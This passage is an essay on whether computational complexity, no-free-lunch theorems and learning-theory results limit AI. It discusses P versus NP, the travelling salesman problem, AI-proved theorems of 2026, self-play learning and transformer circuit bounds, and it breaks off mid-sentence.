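A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of problems within NP are NP-hard, so either all of them have efficient methods or none do. The P versus NP question is whether they do, and it was still open in early December 2026. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that none of these problems has an efficient method.

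A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient method, including methods that don't search for a solution. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow imagines a method that detects a group of mutual friends from a strange numerical coincidence in the network. That method fails, but a proof must exclude all such tricks at once. A reader objected that the halting proof also excludes infinitely many methods. Another replied that the halting proof only has to show that no method ever works, which is easier than showing that no method works quickly. Maier explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026) that researchers have also proved that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle the question.

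AI recently settled a close relative of the question. Take an n × n table of numbers. The permanent is a certain sum of products of its entries, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs in front of half the products. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the permanent has none, if the calculation may use only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

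2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The theorem does not settle P versus NP, because computers are not restricted to adding and multiplying. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that it raised his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%. (Scott Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin.)

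### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. With 20 cities, we can fix the starting point and visit the other 19 in 19! orders. Each tour appears twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need about two years to check them all. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ tours, and the same computer would need more than 10⁶³ years.

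But in 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues solved an instance with 85,900 cities and proved that their tour was the shortest possible. The "cities" were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. They started from an easier version of the problem, in which a tour may use fractions of a road. Its best solution can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. They then kept adding rules that every real tour obeys, splitting the problem into cases when necessary, until the bound reached the length of a tour they already had. This took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, but they never had to list every possible tour.

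The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but typical instances may still be manageable. A program can exploit the structure of cities on a map. For example, uncrossing a tour that crosses its own path always makes it shorter, so the program can ignore all such tours.

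Most people who plan routes also don't need the shortest one. Keld Helsgaun found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that.

Sometimes even approximate answers are hard to find. If the distances between cities can be any numbers, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this result implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. But these results also concern the worst case.

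Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases. Anyone with a computer can multiply two random 1,000-digit primes, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. An approximate answer doesn't help, because a nearly correct key can't decrypt a message. But nobody has proved that this problem is hard, so a new method could make it easy.

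### Does hardness cap superintelligence?

Raye argues that if P ≠ NP, even superintelligent systems would face limits in scheduling, planning and simulation, because the number of possibilities in such problems grows exponentially. These systems might search more cleverly than people do, but some searches would still take millions of years.

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of n items, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Quantum computers would not remove this difficulty, because the best general quantum method for searching through N possibilities takes about √N steps. Searching all the possible tours of 60 cities would still take about 8 × 10³⁹ steps.

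In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), Gwern Branwen replied to arguments of this kind. He pointed out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Methods that take n² and 1,000n² steps count as equally efficient, but a job that takes a day with the first takes nearly three years with the second. Branwen also argued that approximate answers are often good enough, and that a small advantage can decide a contest. For example, a player who wins 55% of independent rounds will win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time.

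Board games support Branwen's argument. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that the number of steps needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Programs still beat every human champion on the ordinary board without playing perfectly, because they only have to play better than people, and the theorem applies to people too.

The value of a small advantage depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so a superintelligence would gain nothing. A delivery company whose routes are already within 1% of the best possible can save at most 1% with better software. Some tasks, such as breaking a well-designed cipher, require an exact answer, and even a computer a thousand times faster than any other may fail to find it.

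If P ≠ NP, hardness therefore rules out an AI that can solve every problem, but it doesn't show where between human performance and perfection AI will stop. Hardness may also matter less than it once seemed to. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that "we are running out of examples" of things, apart from breaking codes, that one could do with P = NP but can't already do by other means.

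### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Theorems about computation would seem to limit AI directly in mathematics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. Before the AI proofs of 2026, the philosophers Dean and Naibo used such results in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* to argue that AI would not make it much easier to settle important open questions.

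One argument for limits on AI has three premises. First, finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and it is roughly as hard as deciding, in general, whether a statement follows from the axioms. Second, for many mathematical theories, this general problem is extremely hard or unsolvable. Third, if a problem is that hard, no computer we could build will solve it in general.

The second premise is well supported. A method can settle every statement even in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the work required grows faster than exponentially. Rabin warned that even the shortest proof of a quite short statement will often be too long to produce in practice.

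Dean and Naibo realised that mathematicians want answers to particular questions and don't need one method that answers them all. So they also argued from experience that computers had mostly succeeded by brute force. In 2016, for example, a program showed that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Brute force can find an example or check a finite number of cases, but it can't prove a statement about all whole numbers by checking them one at a time. Many famous conjectures are statements of this kind, and Dean and Naibo knew of no important one that a computer had settled.

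In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain test, so checking numbers one by one could never have proved it. The new proofs also don't look like the products of blind search. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that its proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

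Dean and Naibo had acknowledged that enough successes of this kind might make their argument obsolete. The theorems still hold, and no program will ever settle every mathematical question, but we can learn little from them about which questions people will find interesting. Their argument failed in moving from the general problem to the questions mathematicians actually ask. Mathematicians tend to choose questions that connect to what they already know, and we have no reason to think these are as hard as the worst cases.

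In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his informal proofs. He now writes in Computational Complexity that he "failed to imagine" that within five years AI would find the proofs itself. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss whatever AI has just done and promise to be impressed by the next thing.

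### Beating n log n

Researchers can also be wrong about how hard a problem is. For millennia, mathematicians believed that the method taught in schools was the fastest way to multiply, according to *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). That method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1960, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster way.

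Much of complexity theory still rests on conjectures about what is hard. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed several strong ones that nobody could be certain of but that he did not expect anyone to disprove soon. They included the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true, and the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof of even the weaker, ordinary exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis was that the time needed to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula, so that the whole formula comes out true, must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

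The Fourier transform once seemed to need far more steps than it does. It takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound wave, and works out the strength of n different frequencies in it. Computing each frequency separately takes about n steps, or n² in total. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which separates the samples in odd positions from those in even positions, transforms each half and combines the results in about n more steps. It treats each half in the same way, and since n can be halved only about log₂ n times, the total is about n log₂ n steps. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. MRI scanners and mobile phones rely on this method.

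For sixty years n log n was the standard, though nobody knew whether the log n factor was necessary. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that it is for calculations that never multiply by a constant larger than one. Many specialists were more confident about a closely related task, multiplying two n-bit numbers. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had found a way to do this in about n log n steps, and Harvey recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that most people in the field thought this was the best possible.

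On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published methods for both tasks that take fewer than n log n steps. For multiplication, the number of steps grows as

n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸².

This ε is so small that log n would need more than 10⁵⁴ digits for the formula to give a value half as large as n log n. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) therefore described the new transform as faster only in "some VERY theoretical sense". Harvey, however, considered the improvement enormous, because earlier advances had removed factors that grow far more slowly than any power of log n. He called the new bound "utterly ridiculous" because, unlike most of OpenAI's other results, it had not been expected to be true.

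Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI proved how many steps the Fourier transform really needs in the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the model, called a linear circuit. Each step takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by a constant of any size and adds the results. The cost is the number of such steps. OpenAI proved that every circuit for the transform needs at least

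c · n√(log n)

steps, for some constant c. It also showed that n(log n)^(1/2+δ) steps are enough, up to a constant factor, for any δ greater than zero, however small. The two bounds therefore almost meet.

To prove the lower bound, OpenAI's system showed that if a circuit had too few steps, one could split the table of numbers that defines the transform into two simple parts, one built from only a few independent rows and the other mostly zeros. It then proved that no such split exists. To prove the upper bound, it processed many inputs together so that a fairly simple polynomial gives almost all the results exactly, and then corrected the few exceptions. The proof-checking program Lean has verified both bounds.

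No future AI, however capable, will find a linear circuit that beats the lower bound. But the bound applies only to linear circuits, and a real computer can also manipulate the individual bits of a number.

The discovery will change very little in practice. Maier estimates that on a million samples even a perfect implementation would be at most four or five times faster, before counting constant factors that could cancel the gain. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time of real programs. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of the recent algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to be useful on inputs of any realistic size. Fortnow likewise expects that the method that disproved the exponential-time hypothesis will never run faster than the programs people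 already use.

Many researchers had been too optimistic about matrix multiplication. The usual method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and they thought the best possible method would take close to n², roughly the time needed to write the tables down. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI proved on the same day as the Fourier result that the true exponent is 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, n^(9/4) is ten times n².

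## Can learning from data take AI past the human level?

Even when a problem has a fast solution, a machine still has to find it. Most current AI systems find solutions by learning from examples, so critics have looked for limits on what learning can achieve. One argument is that no learner can be good at everything. Another is that learning to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation. The most intuitive argument is that a system trained on human work can't outdo the people who produced it.

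### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved several results they called "no free lunch" theorems. For learning, the result is that all methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, if we average over every possible problem with equal weight.

Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and a learner sees two days and has to predict the third. One learner, the copier, predicts that the third day will be like the second. Another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite. There are eight possible three-day records:

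| Days 1 and 2 | Day 3 | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun, sun | sun | right | wrong |
| sun, sun | rain | wrong | right |
| sun, rain | sun | wrong | right |
| sun, rain | rain | right | wrong |
| rain, sun | sun | right | wrong |
| rain, sun | rain | wrong | right |
| rain, rain | sun | wrong | right |
| rain, rain | rain | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight records. No rule can do better, because whatever the weather on the first two days, the third is sunny in one record and rainy in the other. A longer history doesn't help, because even after 29 days of sun, the 30th is sunny in one record and rainy in another.

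In most real places the copier would win, because weather tends to persist. The theorem doesn't reflect this because it counts every possible record equally, and most possible records look like a series of coin tosses. Of the billion or so possible 30-day records, only about one in 3,700 has five or fewer changes between sun and rain.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who notes that the problems worth solving in our universe are far from an even sample of all conceivable problems. A learner can do well on them if its starting assumptions, called its inductive bias, happen to fit. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues have argued that neural networks work well partly because their biases suit regularities in physics, such as the tendency of things to affect mostly what is near them.

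People have inductive biases too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, imagines scrambling the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve. He is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn just as well from pictures scrambled in this way as from normal ones, since its design doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to both learners and doesn't show which will do better on the problems we care about.

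The theorem still applies to an AI that contains many algorithms and chooses among them, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion, because the procedure for choosing is itself a method of learning. But an AI doesn't need to escape the theorem, because the theorem is about averages over mostly random problems.

### Should AI specialise?

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which uses the theorem to argue about what developers should build. The paper argues that human intelligence isn't general, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

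They conclude that no system could feasibly be good at every computable task, because a finite supply of energy divided among infinitely many tasks would leave almost none for each. They propose a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialized AIs to do best, and doubt that one AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry would match a specialized AI at either task.

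Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about brains with unlimited resources and the other about brains as they are.

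The case for specialists doesn't really follow from the theorem, because useful tasks all come from the same world and often share structure. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning such tasks together can help, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for capacity. They also count a general model as specialised if it sends different questions to different parts of its network. That makes their view hard to test, because a successful general model could always turn out to contain specialists. The model that wrote six games for Mollick's keyboard also built a literature course, which at least shows that one system can be useful at very different things. Goldfeder and colleagues do expect AI to go well past the human level.

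### A theorem about learning to be human

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning from human data can't even reach the human level in practice. They define a problem called AI-by-Learning, in which an engineer can draw as many examples as they like, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations.

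They set the bar for success very low:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random looks human. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, it is 1%. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length n. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of n.

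Van Rooij and colleagues also give the engineer examples without errors and allow any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists.

The proof depends on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. We know that either some short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. Work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient method can tell which is true, given a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

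Suppose we had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviours, then test the program it produced on new strings. If the program beat chance, we would know that the labels were predictable, and if it kept failing over many attempts, we would know that they were not. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations.

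### The disputed step

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof fails where it gives the puzzle's strings to the learning method. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, so its failure on strings from an arbitrary source doesn't show whether it can do that. The proof uses the same symbol, 𝒟, for both sources, which makes the switch easy to miss.

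The appendix to the original paper requires the method to work for every source of examples. The proof can succeed under that definition, but it then shows only that no efficient method can learn every function, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is a much narrower target. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves, which rules out nearly all the patterns that a learner would otherwise have to consider.

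Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that this task is intractable too. But in 2012 a neural network learned to sort these photographs into 1,000 categories, and the right category was among its five best guesses about 85% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases may be solvable, but a photograph with many thousands of pixels isn't a small case.

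One could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as able to solve "arbitrary new problems", and a person with pen and paper can follow almost any set of instructions. Guerzhoy answers that people usually write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier job. Leaving them out can create tasks that are impossible but uninteresting, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key.

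None of this shows that learning will reach the human level, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution: if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, our existence would be extremely unlikely. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that making intelligence is intractable in general, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution didn't have.

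Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their conclusion, and in a 2026 paper they again warned psychologists against using AI models in place of human minds. Radboud University quotes them as saying that research on such models will "never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". They may be right about psychology even if the theorem fails, because a system can give correct answers without reaching them as people do. For the same reason, a valid proof that AI can't behave like people wouldn't rule out AI outperforming them.

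### Can a student outdo its teachers?

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote. If it did this perfectly, it would presumably write as they do, mistakes included, so it seems it could at best match them.

But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author probably started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty. No model can do this for very large numbers, so the example shows only that the training task can require more ability than the people who wrote the text had.

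A model can also do better than the people it learns from by averaging out their errors. If 60% of club players find the right move in a chess position and the rest make various mistakes, a model that learns these percentages and always plays the most common move will get the position right every time. Averaging works only if people make different mistakes, because if 60% of the players shared one misconception, the model would get the position wrong every time.

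In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case of this. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, but for every correctly labelled image they added 100 with random labels. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, including those that were right by chance. The network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly, because the random labels cancelled out, leaving the effect of the correct ones.

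*Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested the idea on chess. A model was trained on online games between players rated at most 1,000, which is a beginner's level. When it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. With a gap that size, the stronger player should take roughly 95% of the points. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity in the games. Averaging can remove players' random mistakes, but it can't supply a good move that hardly any of them play.

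A reader of many texts can also combine facts that no single author had put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, had unusually viscous blood. No paper had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea for some patients. Language models are trained on far more text than Swanson could have read, so they may be able to draw similar conclusions even if they only recombine what people wrote.

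### Learning without teachers

The imitation argument also assumes that a system learns only from human examples, but Go-playing programs have also learned from games against themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began by studying about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that surprised the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in 10,000, but played it because its own analysis favoured it.

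Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The program used these to search possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to choose the better move directly and to predict who would win the game. Repeating this made the network stronger, which made the search stronger too. After three days the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

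DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. It was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. Human examples had helped AlphaGo get started, but copying them more accurately did not produce stronger play. DeepMind then used the same self-teaching method to train AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

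The rules of a board game decide who has won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from the results without anyone grading them. Most work has no rules that settle the result in this way. If people have to grade the results, the system can learn only from differences that they notice. This limits the system less than imitation does, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written.

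### New abilities or old ones?

In mathematics and programming, as in board games, a program can often check the result. Researchers agree that reinforcement learning on such problems makes language models more accurate. Since 2025 they have disputed whether it gives the models new abilities or only helps them use abilities they already had.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. But when the models had hundreds of attempts and needed only one correct answer, the base models caught up and usually solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models favour solutions they could already find, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

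Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that many of the untrained models' successes could be lucky guesses. In one of the competitions that Yue and colleagues used, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their lead. But guessing can't explain all of the untrained models' successes. Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning in most of the cases they checked, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never works.

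Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on in every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It could then apply longer sequences that it had never practised. Training it to copy correct solutions instead did not have this effect.

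These results can all be true. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They found that reinforcement learning produced new abilities when earlier training had covered the basics and the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model. It added little when the problems were much too easy or much too hard.

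The dispute also depends on how many attempts one counts. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so even an untrained one would eventually print any proof if it had unlimited attempts. In that sense, training can't add an ability. But an ability that appears once in a trillion attempts is useless, and a training method that makes it appear every time changes what the system can do in practice. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they can't have copied those proofs from their training text.

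### Is there anything special about the human level?

Even if learning has no ceiling at the human level, progress might still stop there for some other reason. Google DeepMind's safety research assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI won't stop improving at a task once it matches the best person at it (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

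They begin with tasks at which AI is already superhuman. In 2024 the best chess program was rated 3,643, while Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014. They calculate that this gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against him, though the figure is approximate because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. They also mention Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist can.

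All these systems were built for narrow purposes, so Shah and colleagues add that AI is becoming more general, and expect superhuman performance to spread to more tasks as it does. They conceded in April 2025 that general systems were still well below experts at many things. Their best example of a general system performing well was OpenAI's o1, which had beaten people with doctorates on graduate-level science questions and ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are much stronger evidence, because AI did better than experts on open problems that the experts themselves had chosen.

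Finally, they looked for a principled reason why AI should stop at the human level and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal" and accept that such a reason may exist. A failed search is weak evidence on its own, especially when the people searching work for a company that is trying to build superhuman AI. But they point out that the superhuman systems they list seem to work quite differently from people, so there is no obvious reason for both to stop at the same point. They take the possibility of superhuman AI seriously without being certain of it, because people would find it hard to supervise and safety plans made for weaker systems might then fail.

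Software engineer Steve Newman argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that people are bad at many things, which is a reason to expect that AI can go well beyond the human level. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A cheap smartphone can do more such multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because evolution never favored skill at arithmetic. People are much better suited to chess, which involves complex patterns. Computers took decades to overtake the best players, and their lead is far smaller than in arithmetic.

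Newman doubts that the brain is close to the best possible design for science or business either, since these are also recent activities. He allows that human ability might be near a limit in some areas. For example, perhaps no intelligence can predict the results of experiments well enough to avoid doing them one at a time. He calls the idea coherent but sees no evidence that people are at such a limit. He is less sure how soon machines will match human judgment, which might require another breakthrough.

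People can also be surprisingly bad at tasks close to ones they do well. Yampolskiy cites Chollet's example of the travelling salesman problem. People are quite good at finding a short tour, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. Programs can also estimate a person's age, or predict whether they smoke, from a photograph of the retina, which Yampolskiy lists among the things no unaided person can do.

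The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. Kelly adds that every physical quantity we know of is finite, so every dimension of intelligence must be finite too, and he asks why humans can't be at the maximum.

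Kelly is right that no single scale captures intelligence, but we can still compare an AI with experts on a list of tasks. Knowing that a quantity has a maximum also doesn't tell us how close we are to it. Light, which sets the limit on speed, is more than 20 million times faster than the fastest sprinter. Kelly himself says that calculators and search engines already exceed us in some dimensions, so we can't be at the maximum in all of them.

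Kelly also thinks that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because every design involves trade-offs. A reply to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that many of the trade-offs that constrain evolved brains need not apply to AI. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and be small enough at birth to pass through the mother's pelvis. A data centre can use millions of times as much power, and its owners can add buildings. Engineers still face trade-offs, but they often have the resources to run a separate system for each job and connect them.

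Some writers go further than Kelly and suggest that intelligence approaches an upper limit, where more of it brings almost no benefit. This is true of some tasks, such as noughts and crosses. To establish a limit on intelligence in general, they would have to show that people are close to the best possible performance on most tasks that matter. People were not close to it in chess, Go or predicting protein shapes, and nobody knew how far away they were until a machine overtook them.

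## Do the limits proved for language models bind the systems in use?

Theorists have also proved limits for language models. Each theorem is about a simplified model under stated conditions, such as that it must answer at once or can never say "I don't know". The systems people use often don't meet these conditions, and then the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Answering in one pass

In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention lets all positions in the text gather information from other positions at the same time. This makes transformers fast to train, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long question gets no more successive steps than a short one.

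To study what a transformer can compute, theorists compare it with a circuit, a network of simple switches called gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Some may be majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. The proof assumes the model can store its numbers with slightly more digits as the input gets longer. Real models use a fixed number of digits, so this assumption is generous.

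Some problems seem to need more successive steps than this. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of working out where ball 5 ends up after a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two of five numbered balls. The answer depends on the order of the swaps. A shallow circuit can work out whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, because it only has to count the flips and their order doesn't matter. Following the pieces in a chess game can be as hard as tracking the balls if the record gives only the squares each piece moved from and to.

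The ball problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, in which a circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can solve the problem in one pass for every list of swaps. Most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently.

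Even if the conjecture is true, it matters less for lists of realistic length. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, repeating until one rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and about twenty for a million, so a model with enough layers could handle any list people are likely to give it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained transformers on such problems and found that they learned something close to the pairing method. Some of the models first narrowed down the possible answers by working out whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

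People face a similar limit when they have to answer immediately. A nerve cell takes several thousandths of a second to respond, so someone who must answer within half a second has time for only about a hundred successive steps. With more time, a person would follow the swaps one by one.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can do the same by writing the new order of the balls after each swap, so that it never has to apply more than one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain of thought affects what a transformer can solve. The last row of this table comes from results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect:

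| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most the problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | little or nothing more |
| about n | any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading, including the five balls |
| up to any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | anything that any computer can solve |

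These results use a slightly idealised transformer. To prove that it can do whatever a computer does, theorists have it imitate a simple machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, but it can write down each step the machine takes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the earlier moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

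A longer chain of thought also never stops being useful, at least in theory. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November that for any reasonable limit of r steps, where r is at least the length of the input, a transformer can solve some problems in

r^(1+ε)

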